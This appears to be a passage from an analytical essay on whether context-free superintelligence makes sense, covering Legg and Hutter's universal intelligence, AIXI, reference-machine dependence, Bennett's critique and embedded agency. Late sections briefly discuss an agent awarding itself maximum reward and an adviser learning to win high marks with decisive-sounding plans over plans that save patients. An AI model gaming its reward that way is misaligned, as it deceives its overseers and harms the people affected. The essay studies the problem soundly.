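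Felin and Holweg also imagine a language model in 1633, the year of Galileo's trial, trained on everything anyone had written. Nearly all those texts put the Earth at the centre of the universe, so the model would call Galileo deluded. A model trained only to continue old texts might well do so. But developers also train models by rewarding answers that pass a test, such as proofs that a computer can check, and an answer can pass even if it is unpopular. Felin and Holweg's stronger point is that somebody has to build the telescope. An AI that can't make observations or order experiments will have trouble overturning a consensus, however well it reasons. People can reduce this limitation by giving the AI more access to the world.

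### The abstraction barrier

Alexander Lerchner, one of Genewein's co-authors at Google DeepMind, suggests a deeper limit called the abstraction barrier. An AI trained mainly on human writing learns concepts that people have already formed, such as force and cause. It may be unable to form new concepts of the same kind, in which case its advantage over people would come only from speed and memory. As an illustration, Genewein and colleagues imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only scientific knowledge from before Newton in that text. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

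Nobody alive in 1650 could have done so either. Physicists needed more than two centuries of new mathematics, instruments and measurements. The thought experiment therefore compares one model that has only texts with a whole civilisation that could also use telescopes. It doesn't show whether the model would do worse than a person who had only the same texts.

Lerchner himself expects a barrier because he thinks computation only handles symbols, and a being with experience must first decide which physical states count as which symbols. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), which defends him, stresses that his main target is the idea that AI systems could be conscious. To conclude that discovery is also limited, we would need to assume that only a conscious being can form a useful new concept. Chess provides some evidence against this assumption. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*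 (2025) cites work in which researchers found concepts in a game-playing program that were new to people, then taught them to four top grandmasters. But the pieces and squares of chess are already defined, so this doesn't show that a program could form the concept of force from raw measurements.

Genewein and colleagues treat the barrier as an open question and don't think it would necessarily prevent superintelligence. Large groups of AIs might get past human level even if no single one did, and future systems might learn new concepts by interacting with the world. They would then have to test each concept against reality, and thinking faster doesn't speed up physical processes such as chemical reactions. This would make AI progress slower than its proponents hope, which is a much milder criticism than the claim that no algorithm could do it.

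In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), also of Google DeepMind, makes a similar argument about Einstein. In a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein described discovery as a jump from experience to axioms, followed by deduction. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly have done the deductions for general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump. There was too little data in 1915 for Einstein to have found his theory by generalising from examples. Zahavy proposes giving AI a physically consistent model of the world that draws on more than text. That would also be a program, so he is criticising only one kind of algorithm.

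### Models that know only the past

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a more even contest in February 2026. Researchers would train a model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. They would have to train a new model on old texts alone because, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains, telling a modern model to forget later knowledge doesn't reliably remove it.

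Several teams have now built such models for various purposes. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small one on texts from 1800 to 1875. It produces analogies for unfamiliar things, such as "hypertrophied lung" for a computer. This is a new combination of old ideas, but it wouldn't help anyone build or use a computer.

Zhang (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve Einstein-style scientific breakthroughs?"), reports that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on texts from before 1900 and told it about findings such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal in ways the wave theory of light couldn't explain. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. But it didn't develop the suggestion, and it mostly failed, imitating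 the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were connected.

Hla had also given the model, GPT-1900, more help than Einstein got. He chose the puzzling observations for it, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many odd results were worth worrying about. He also supplied Einstein's thought experiment about a person in a lift, which was an important step towards general relativity. According to the model card for one version, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, he used reinforcement learning to teach it to explain why such observations conflict with nineteenth-century physics.

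The failures are still weak evidence for an abstraction barrier, because these models were trained on relatively little text. GPT-1900 learned from 22 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of old text. Felin and Holweg say some current models learned from 13 trillion, almost 600 times as many. Talkie, one of the largest historical models, learned from 260 billion tokens of pre-1930 English, a fiftieth of the 13 trillion. Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment requires as much old text as current models are trained on, which nobody has.

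A success in Hassabis's test would also be hard to interpret, because the model might have seen text written after its cut-off. Nick Levine and colleagues found that their model with a 1930 cut-off could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, because archives contain wrong dates and later material gets mixed in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a check on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025, in which the model's knowledge broadly matched the intended cut-off. But such a check could miss a single footnote about relativity, which could be enough to spoil Hassabis's test.

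Simulated worlds avoid this problem because researchers can decide what the laws are. Zhang describes a study in which Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues trained a model on many artificial solar systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but when the researchers looked for the law of gravity behind its answers, they found a different wrong law for each solar system. Other programs have done better with simpler systems. According to BBC Science Focus, in 2009 a program at Cornell University recovered Newton's second law from measurements of a swinging pendulum, and in 2018 an "AI physicist" at MIT worked out the laws of several simulated worlds and combined some of them into more general theories. So an algorithm can find a law that nobody has given it, at least when people have chosen a simple system and decided what to measure.

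In May 2026, an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős, and Mullainathan considers the disproof a real conceptual advance. He says the AI introduced some small new abstractions rather than finding the answer by brute force, though it was still combining ideas from the existing literature. If he is right, the barrier isn't absolute, since a system trained on human concepts has added a few of its own. Nobody has yet shown that such a system can make a jump as large as Einstein's, which very few people have done either.

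## Universal intelligence: a measure over all computable tasks

Anyone who calls context-free intelligence incoherent has to explain what is wrong with an exact definition of it. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of this definition mathematically. Legg and Hutter are also two of Genewein's co-authors, and their formula underlies that group's "continuum of intelligence".

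### Agent, environment and reward

In Legg and Hutter's set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward after any such history. Only the agent's rule matters, so the agent could be a program, an impossibly large table of ready-made answers, or a person pushing buttons.

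In one of their examples, someone tosses two 50-cent coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, exactly one head comes up half the time, so the best agent always guesses one. If the coins are heavily biased, an agent that keeps count will notice and change its guess.

Legg and Hutter score an agent π in an environment μ by its expected total reward, V(π, μ). Which of two agents has the higher total can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 in every round, while another earns 0.2 in each of the first 80 rounds as it experiments and 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 rounds, but the second leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. Legg and Hutter didn't want to pick a time scale, so they admit only environments whose rewards can never total more than 1. Each environment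 then determines the balance between early and late rewards.

They interpret "a wide range of environments" as every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer could calculate. They want to reward flexibility. They point out that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, but Deep Blue, the computer that beat him in 1997, would be useless until people reworked it.

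### Weighting by simplicity

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight in an average. Legg and Hutter weight them by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Nearly everyone continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although the formula 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also produces those four numbers, followed by 58.

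Kolmogorov complexity is an exact measure of simplicity. The complexity *K* of a string of 0s and 1s is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a trillion 0s has low complexity, because a short program can print 0 over and over. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves, because there are far more strings of any given length than there are much shorter programs. Fewer than one string in 500 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the string itself.

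No algorithm can compute *K* for every string. If one could, a program under a million bits could use it to find and print the first string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

The complexity of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it, and its weight is 2^(−*K*). Each extra bit halves the weight. This is also the chance of writing the program by tossing a coin for every bit, so a ten-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024. Weights of this kind make up the universal prior, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. It gives every computable environment some weight, however complicated the environment is. An agent's universal intelligence is then

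Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−*K*(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all the environments μ.

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A specialist that earns a reward of 1 in the most complex environment and nothing in the others scores about 0.001. A simple learner that earns 0.8 in the first, 0.4 in the second and nothing in the third scores 0.1 + 0.0125 = 0.1125, over a hundred times as much. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program for this reason.

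They are less sure how people would score. Much of the human brain deals specifically with information from human senses, so they suggest that people might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. The definition allows this surprising result because it leaves out everything about the surroundings in which people are clever.

### AIXI

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It is Bostrom's ideal reasoner with the universal prior, and rewards in place of a utility function. After each observation and reward, it revises its probabilities and takes the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will keep choosing as well as it can. AIXI needs no separate instruction to experiment, because it tries something new whenever it expects the information to be worth more than the reward it gives up.

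The agent with the highest average score can still do worse than others in particular environments. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" He gives you the note if you say yes and keeps it if you say no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will be saying yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that note. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may say no and survive. The intelligent player still ranks higher on the measure, because yes is the better answer in most simple environments that fit the first twelve rounds.

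Nobody can build AIXI, because it would have to compute *K* and then examine an unmanageable number of futures. Nobody can calculate an agent's exact score either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, note that the measure is computable only in the limit, which makes it hard to turn into a practical test. But an uncomputable measure can still be clearly defined, as Turing's halting problem is.

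### No free lunch

Some critics argue that universal intelligence is impossible because of a theorem about search. As Wolpert and Macready summarise it, any two algorithms perform equally well on average across all possible problems.

An engineer is looking for water at three sites and can afford two boreholes. Each site is either wet (1) or dry (0), so the eight possible maps are 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. If she drills at the first site and then the second, she fails only on 000 and 001. If she drills at the third and then the first, she fails only on 000 and 010. Choosing the second site based on the first result doesn't help. The first borehole finds water on four of the maps. On the other four it is dry, and whichever site she tries next is wet on two of them. So every plan that doesn't drill the same site twice succeeds on six of the eight maps.

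The plans are equal because every map has equal weight in the average, so she learns nothing about the other sites if the first is dry. Suppose a geologist says that 100 has a probability of one half and that the other seven maps share the rest equally. Drilling at the first site and then the second now succeeds with probability 6/7, but drilling at the second and then the third does so with probability only 3/7. Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) state in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that all search methods perform equally by every standard if and only if maps with the same number of wet sites, such as 100, 010 and 001, are equally likely.

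Legg and Hutter's measure doesn't meet this condition, because it gives simple environments more weight, so the theorem doesn't refute it. But the theorem does show that one method can be better than another on average only if some problems count for more than others. Anyone who ranks agents by general ability must therefore assume something about the problems those agents will face, as Legg and Hutter do with their weighting.

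In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence that an assumption like this suits our world. Nearly all randomly generated datasets are impossible to compress, but the real ones they examined compress well. They also rearranged tables of data, such as airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks learned from these images even though the tables had no spatial pattern, because such networks favour simple regularities of any kind. This helps explain why one type of network can now do jobs that used to require many specialised programs.

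In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025), economists who study decisions with incomplete data, are not persuaded by appeals to Occam's razor. They know of no serious foundation for the belief that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They think "simplicity" is vague and that the world contains plenty of both simplicity and complexity. Their view is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' paper. Real data can be far more regular than random data, which is enough for the theorem not to apply, even if each extra bit of complexity doesn't make an environment exactly half as likely. Goldblum and colleagues' data also come from problems in which people had already decided what to predict.

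A problem can also be simple to describe but hard to solve. Everitt and colleagues consider maps with a single wet site. If there are a million sites, a program needs only about 20 bits to specify the wet one, plus a fixed amount for the rest of the description, whereas an arbitrary map takes about a million bits. Yet if every site is equally likely to be the wet one, any search method needs about 500,000 boreholes on average, because a dry borehole doesn't indicate where to drill next. Under the universal prior, some methods beat others, but the prior gives maps with one wet site extra weight, so the average search time still grows in proportion to the number of sites, even for an uncomputable method. Everitt and colleagues add that the proportion may be tiny, so this limit may matter very little in practice.

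### The choice of machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Sorting a list may take a single command in one language and twenty lines in another. Kolmogorov complexity is therefore relative to a reference machine, a universal computer that in effect fixes the language. Mathematicians often ignore this dependence because any such machine can run another's programs with a translator, so changing the machine changes every complexity by at most the length of the translator.

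If the task is only to predict what comes next, the change adds at most a limited number of mistakes. A predictor sees the next observation whatever it predicted, so it eventually corrects a bad start, but an agent sees only the results of its own actions. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses this difference to show that AIXI has no similar protection.

Suppose an agent sends an ambulance out every day by either the coast road or the hill road and receives a reward from 0 to 1 for each trip. The coast road earns 0.3 on average. The hill road would earn 0.9, but the agent has never tried it. The agent's prior gives a probability of 0.9 to a peculiar theory in which rewards continue as normal while the ambulance keeps to the coast road, but are 0 forever after a single trip by the hill road. The remaining 0.1 covers all the other computable environments.

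If the agent keeps to the coast road, it expects an average reward of 0.3. If it tries the hill road, it expects at most

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1,

so it takes the coast road. That evening it updates its beliefs. The peculiar theory makes the same predictions about the coast road as the other environments taken together, so the day's results favour neither, and the probabilities stay at 0.9 and 0.1. The next morning the agent does the same calculation and gets the same answer, and so on for ever. It will try the hill road only if it comes to expect less than 0.1 from the coast road.

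Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. They prove that for any policy a computer can follow, some universal prior will make AIXI follow it as long as AIXI expects more than a small amount of reward. The prior still gives every computable environment some weight, and the agent reasons correctly, but the reference machine has a very short program for the world in which departing from the policy leads to disaster. In a task where the agent earns a point for each 0 or 1 it predicts correctly, such a prior could make AIXI get only a third of them right, which is worse than tossing a coin. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops a computable version of AIXI from taking any action.

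The intelligence scores also depend on the choice of reference machine. An AIXI built with one machine can score almost as low as possible when another sets the weights. And for any computable policy, including doing nothing, some machine gives it a score close to the highest possible. Legg and Hutter described their measure as objective in 2007, although they admitted in the same paper that changing the machine could alter the ranking. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence.

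Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a guarantee that is defined without reference to the prior. It means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that this is true of every agent. Suppose one agent always presses the left-hand button, and a rival at some point presses the right-hand one. Because the class includes every computable environment, it includes one that gives a reward of 1 for ever to any agent that presses left at that point and 0 for ever to any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good in every environment.

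Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But insisting on a natural machine doesn't yet solve the problem, because nobody has found a satisfactory way to say which machines are natural. If we required a short translator to and from some standard machine, we would still have to choose the standard.

Another remedy is to make the agent explore more than it thinks worthwhile. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a theory at random according to its probability and acts for a while as if it were true. The ambulance agent would have a one in ten chance of acting on an ordinary theory, so it would eventually try the hill road and find that no disaster followed. But if the peculiar theory were true, trying the road would cause the disaster. Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent whose average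 performance approaches the best possible whatever the machine, but they note that it must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. A city can't allow experiments of that kind, such as closing its hospital to see what happens.

Context partly returns through the choice of reference machine, which determines which environments are simple, and therefore which ones the agent expects and which ones count most in its score. The definition of intelligence doesn't specify which machine to use. For Dominitz and Manski, intelligence consists largely in working out which states of the world are realistic, though they concede that "realistic" is vague. AIXI doesn't have to work this out because it considers every computable environment, but the choice of machine determines how much weight it gives each one. Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*,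 goes further and argues that any claim about the performance of software by itself is subjective.

This result still does only limited damage to the context-free picture. The formula has a definite meaning once someone has fixed the machine, and the machine adds only a set of expectations, which is much less context than a body or a purpose. Legg and Hutter also expected that switching from one simple machine to another would make little difference for very capable agents. Leike and Hutter's machines are far from ordinary, and they don't show that the choice among sensible machines would have much effect on whether AIXI ranks as more intelligent than Deep Blue. But they do show that "more intelligent" is an incomplete comparison without mention of where or for what.

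### The defence in 2026

Genewein and colleagues accept much of this. They claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI under the universal prior, not that AIXI earns the most in every environment. This is nearly true by definition, because AIXI is the agent that maximises that quantity. It is true whichever machine defines the prior, as long as the same machine defines the score. They also allow that a specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on any particular set of tests, but they claim that AIXI will eventually overtake it as the tests become broader, provided that both have had the same training data.

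They also consider the objection that the measure includes too many tasks by counting all computable ones. Counting only tasks of current and future human interest would invalidate many of AIXI's guarantees, so they suggest giving those tasks extra weight instead, which could be done by choosing a different reference machine. People would then bring in context explicitly, by choosing a machine that reflects what they care about. The working definition of superintelligence already refers to tasks of human interest, and they say that they don't use the formula literally, so a system could meet their standard even if nobody ever agreed on the right machine.

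Genewein and colleagues suggest remedying a bad prior by collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. This often works well. Suppose a poor choice of machine makes a false theory a thousand times as probable as the true one, but each new observation is twice as likely under the true theory as under the false one. After ten observations, the true theory has gained a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and has caught up.

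The ambulance agent could not use its data to decide between the two theories, because both predicted the same results, and more data of the same kind may never settle the question. Records of other people's trips along the hill road could help. An AI trained on human writing similarly starts with the results of many experiments it did not have to run, but someone still had to run them.

Dominitz and Manski's work on missing data shows how common this is. Suppose a city asks the nurses who left its hospital why they went. Only 60% reply, and half of those blame the cost of housing. If none of the nurses who didn't reply would have blamed housing, the true share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. If all of them would have, it is 70%. Surveying ten times as many nurses wouldn't narrow this range if the response rate stayed the same. The city can assume that the nurses who didn't reply resemble those who did,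 which gives 50%, but the answer then depends on that assumption. To narrow the range without it, the city needs another kind of evidence, such as records of where the nurses moved. An AI might think to look for those records, but it couldn't work out the true share from the survey alone, however well it reasoned.

Genewein and colleagues acknowledge other gaps in the theory. AIXI is uncomputable, and the existing approximations are impractical. AIXI also can't represent itself as part of the world, because it considers only computable worlds, although researchers have begun to extend the theory to agents that are part of their environments. They add that the average over all computable worlds may not be the relevant measure for building systems useful in ours. They think the theory gives some support to the idea that today's methods could lead to superintelligence, because training a huge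 model to predict text resembles a limited version of how AIXI learns. They call these arguments "neither complete nor conclusive".

### Where the reward comes from

In all these results, the agent receives its reward from outside. Legg and Hutter chose this arrangement so that they could set any goal without having to explain it to the agent, as a trainer teaches a dog with treats. They mention that an agent may do badly either because it can't solve the task or because it hasn't worked out what the task is, and the score doesn't distinguish the two. They also concede that a separate "goal system", which observes the environment and gives out rewards, would be more accurate, since the universe itself doesn't give rewards. The agent can't control its own rewards, because it could then award itself the maximum.

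The city with the failing hospital has no such signal, so someone would first have to supply one. Lives saved and lives saved per dollar would each give a well-defined environment, though they favoured different plans. The measure includes both environments, and an agent with a high score would do well in either, but the formula does not determine which one the city should choose.

Proponents can reply that the council itself could supply the rewards by giving each piece of advice a mark from 0 to 1. If the councillors' reactions are computable, this setup is one of the environments in Legg and Hutter's sum, even if the councillors change their minds halfway through. The agent would have to find out what they wanted, so the formula covers some problems in which nobody has stated the test of success in advance.

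But the agent would be learning how to get high marks. If the councillors gave the best marks to plans that sounded decisive, an agent that had learned to give them such plans would score higher than one whose dull advice saved more patients. Someone could correct this by basing the marks on the number of patients saved, or by letting the nurses and villagers give marks too. The agent couldn't use its rewards to judge whether either change would be an improvement, because each would give it different rewards to maximise.

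## Disembodied intelligence and its dependence on hardware and surroundings

Legg and Hutter's agent receives its rewards from outside, and it is also outside its environment. Nothing that happens in the environment can damage the agent, slow it down or change how it decides. Critics often call such an intelligence disembodied, but the word has several meanings. It can mean that the intelligence needs no particular body, so the same program could run in Dublin or Dallas. It can mean that it has no physical limits and never runs out of time, memory or electricity. Or it can mean that it is outside the world it acts on, like someone playing a video game.

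An AI advising the city about its hospital would be disembodied only in the sense that engineers could move it to another computer. It would still take time and electricity to run, and it would be part of the city's affairs, because nurses might read its draft plan and resign. A critic who points out that all computation takes energy hasn't shown that the program can't be moved. Proponents mostly claim that intelligence is portable, which philosophers call substrate independence, and both Bostrom and Genewein's group accept physical limits. The theoretical agent AIXI has no such limits and isn't part of the environment it acts on.

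Brock (2024) points out in *Intelligence as Computation* that every intelligence has some physical form, whether its thoughts are changes in neurons or in the circuits of a chip. "In a practical sense, nothing can be disembodied," he writes. The dispute is therefore about how much an intelligence depends on its particular body and surroundings.

### Software, interpreter and world

Bennett thinks AI researchers have repeated a mistake of René Descartes, who held that mind and body were different substances that interacted through the pineal gland in the brain. Researchers now imagine a software mind that acts on the world through a computer. Bennett calls this computational dualism. He writes *f*₁ for the software, *f*₂ for the interpreter that turns it into behaviour, and *f*₃ for the world in which the behaviour succeeds or fails. How well the system does is then

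*f*₃(*f*₂(*f*₁)),

which depends on all three.

Suppose a program controls a floodgate by sending a 1 when the river is high and a 0 when it is low. On one machine, a 1 shuts the gate, but on another the wires are reversed, so a 1 opens it. The same program is always right on the first machine and always wrong on the second. Bennett concludes that a claim about the performance of software alone is subjective, because it depends on an interpreter that the claim leaves out. He takes the idea from Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI's ranking depends on the reference machine.

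But a program that sent a signal, checked the gate and changed the signal if necessary would work with either set of wires. It would have to experiment, unlike the ambulance agent, which never tried the hill road. Engineers also design standard computers so that a program gives the same output on all of them and only the speed varies. We can therefore say that a chess program plays well on any standard computer with enough memory. This claim mentions hardware, as Bennett requires, but the program is still portable.

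### A floodgate with four states

Bennett's alternative has no separate software. It begins with the states the world can be in, and treats each fact as the set of states in which that fact is true. A body gives a system a vocabulary, a limited set of facts. A statement is any set of facts from the vocabulary that can all be true together.

The floodgate has four states, because the river is high or low and the gate is shut or open. The vocabulary is "high", "low", "shut" and "open". There are nine statements: the empty one, the four single facts, and the pairs "high and shut", "high and open", "low and shut" and "low and open".

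A task consists of some inputs, which are incomplete descriptions, and the correct outputs, which complete them. A policy is a statement that every output must include. It is correct if it allows all the correct outputs for those inputs and no others. Suppose the system has one example, with the input "high" and the correct output "high and shut". Two policies are correct, "shut" and "high and shut".

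To choose between them, Bennett counts the statements that include each policy and calls this number the policy's weakness. "Shut" has a weakness of 3 because it appears alone, in "high and shut", and in "low and shut". "High and shut" has a weakness of 1. Bennett recommends the correct policy with the greatest weakness, because "explanations should be no more specific than necessary". The system should therefore choose "shut", which also covers a low river.

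A real gate should probably be open when the river is low, but no policy in this vocabulary is correct for both a high and a low river. A fifth fact, "the gate suits the river", would be true when the river is high and the gate is shut, or when the river is low and the gate is open. If the system could also register this fact, it alone would be a correct policy. So a system's body can determine which rules it can learn, as Bennett says.

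This leads to Bennett's upper bound on intelligent behaviour. He measures the utility of a vocabulary for a task by subtracting the number of correct outputs from the weakness of the weakest correct policy. In the example with one input, the utility is 3 − 1 = 2. The most intelligent system possible has the vocabulary with the greatest utility and uses the weakest correct policy in it. Utility is greatest when the vocabulary contains every possible fact. Four states give 16 facts and 942 statements, and 300 states would give more facts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Bennett accepts that no system we can build will reach the bound.

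### Are all tasks equally likely?

The bound relies on Bennett's (2023) proof, in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest*, that the weakest policy is the most likely to generalise, that is, to be correct for a larger task that includes the examples. Bennett proves this assuming that all tasks are equally likely. He later defends the assumption by saying that the environment is impartial, and that any other distribution would imply that the environment prefers some goals.

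The floodgate example shows a problem with the proof. Suppose the larger task has the inputs "high" and "low", and we don't know which outputs are correct when the river is low. The policy "shut" is right if the gate should be shut then too, while "high and shut" is right if no output is correct when the river is low. Each policy is right for exactly one possible task, so if all tasks are equally likely, both policies are equally likely to be right. Adding more inputs doesn't change this.

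Bennett's proof gives "shut" four times the chance of "high and shut". It counts every set of further outputs that a policy allows as a task the policy can solve. But his own definition also requires a policy to exclude the incorrect outputs.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) derives a similar result for ordinary functions. If every possible rule is equally likely at the start, a learner can infer nothing from examples about the cases it hasn't seen. In the same way, the engineer could infer nothing from a dry borehole about the other sites when every map was equally likely.

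Bennett also tested weak policies on binary arithmetic. A program received some of the 16 possible sums with four-bit inputs and had to recover the rest. With 10 examples of addition, the weakest policy gave the complete rule in 27% of trials, and the shortest did so in 13%. With 14 examples, the figures were 68% and 24%. Weakness was a good guide to arithmetic in the notation he used, but addition was not drawn at random from all possible tasks.

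Bennett's criticism of simplicity is more successful. *Is Complexity an Illusion?* (Bennett, 2024) shows that if a vocabulary contains every fact, any policy can take the form of a single fact, so all policies are equally simple. For example, "high and shut" becomes one fact that is true in one state. Simplicity therefore depends on the vocabulary, much as program length depends on the programming language.

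Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence "will be safer, but more limited" than theorists have supposed, because real systems have finite vocabularies and large vocabularies can make tasks intractable. But people have finite vocabularies too, and his argument doesn't show how far above human ability the limit lies. A system could stay within that limit and still far exceed us. A limited system can also be unsafe. The floodgate controller with four facts would keep the gate shut when it ought to be open, while one with a larger vocabulary could learn to open it.

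### Agents inside their world

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what changes when an agent is part of its world. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei is playing a video game. He can hold in his head every game he might be playing, and nothing in the game can affect his brain. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, so it can change her, and she can change herself.

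Emmy can't store a complete description of her surroundings. Suppose a world consists of 1,000 switches, 100 of which are the agent's memory. The memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements and the world has 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the agent must treat many different worlds as the same. An exact record of its own memory would already fill that memory. Demski and Garrabrant add that Emmy might still know the laws of her world and how it began, if both could be described briefly enough, but she could only roughly work out their consequences.

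This is a problem for Bostrom's ideal reasoner, which starts with a list of complete worlds and rules out the wrong ones. If the true world isn't on Emmy's list, her predictions can still be almost as good as those of the best theory she has. But her probabilities may swing back and forth forever, and she may be wrong about causes.

Emmy must also reason about herself. Suppose she can take $5 or $10 and knows herself well enough to be certain that she will take the $10. To find the value of taking the $5, she would have to calculate

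P(result | takes $5) = P(result and takes $5) / P(takes $5) = 0/0,

which has no answer. Agents that use logical proofs can do worse. In logic, "if I take the $10, I get nothing" counts as true whenever the agent doesn't take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for proofs about its options, finds this one and takes the $5, which makes the statement true. With enough time to search, it makes this mistake every time.

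An adviser's forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose 20 nurses will resign from the hospital in any case, plus one more for every two resignations the AI publicly predicts. If it predicts 30, then 35 will leave. Only a prediction of 40 will come true, because 20 + 40/2 = 40. Sometimes no prediction can come true. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone drawing a map of an unfinished road when the builders will see the map and build the road somewhere else.

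People are also smaller than their world, and they usually take the $10. So these problems show that AIXI is a poor model of an embedded superintelligence, not that one is impossible. Demski and Garrabrant stress that a real agent can't simply approximate what AIXI does, because the agent faces problems that AIXI doesn't.

### Putting AIXI into the world

The most direct repair is to have AIXI predict its own actions by the same method it uses to predict everything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, found that this version can fail in a world where each observation repeats the agent's last action. If the sequence of actions is awkward enough, the agent never reliably learns the pattern. They found a correction that works in worlds without chance. They don't know whether the uncorrected agent would ever choose such a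 sequence itself.

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, develop a fuller theory in which an agent considers possible universes and gives more weight to simpler ones. Each universe is a program that describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so what it learns about itself can be evidence about others, especially agents that resemble it.

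They illustrate this with two copies of an AI that must each choose whether to cooperate. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does, and if only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Standard game theory tells each to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other does. But suppose an agent thinks that the other will make the same choice as itself with probability *p*. It then expects 3*p* from cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) = 5 − 4*p* from defecting, so it should cooperate if *p* is above 5/7. For exact copies *p* is 1, and they cooperate. (Many philosophers reject this reasoning, because one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's.)

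The agents also have to predict one another's predictions without getting caught in an endless loop. Meulemans and colleagues prove that there is a predictor whose answers stay consistent even when the agents it describes use it, much as 40 was the consistent forecast for the nurses. Using this predictor, the agents come to hold beliefs that match the universe they are in.

This puts the agent inside its world but doesn't give it physical limits. No computer could run the predictor, and all the agents must consult the same one, which guarantees much of their agreement in advance. The theory also requires the true universe to be among those the agent considers. Meulemans and colleagues expect any practical version to violate this requirement, and they don't know how much of the benefit would survive. They also leave open how an agent could safely rewrite its own goals or methods. The problem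 of the untried hill road may even get worse, because the agent can treat its own departure from routine as a sign that it lives in a bad universe.

### What a body contributes

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Bennett quotes, offered a practical alternative to storing a model of the world: "The best model of the world is the world itself." A hospital robot that needs to know whether a bed is free can go and look. This saves memory, but it works only for things that already exist, so a robot couldn't use it to find a city's population in 2050.

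Supporters of embodied cognition go further and hold that the body shapes thinking itself. The most radical version, enactivism, takes its name from *The Embodied Mind* (1991) by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains its central idea that perception, thought and action make one another possible, so a mind doesn't first form a picture of the world and then act on it. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), enactivists, like Jaeger, also stress that living systems continually regenerate themselves.

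*Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)* (2025) describes the hypothesis, held by some researchers, that only a system with a physical body could have general intelligence like ours. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) finds good evidence that human concepts grow out of sensing and moving, but concludes that the claim that all general intelligence requires a body goes beyond the evidence. Studies of people can show how one kind of mind develops, but not that a mind can't develop any other way.

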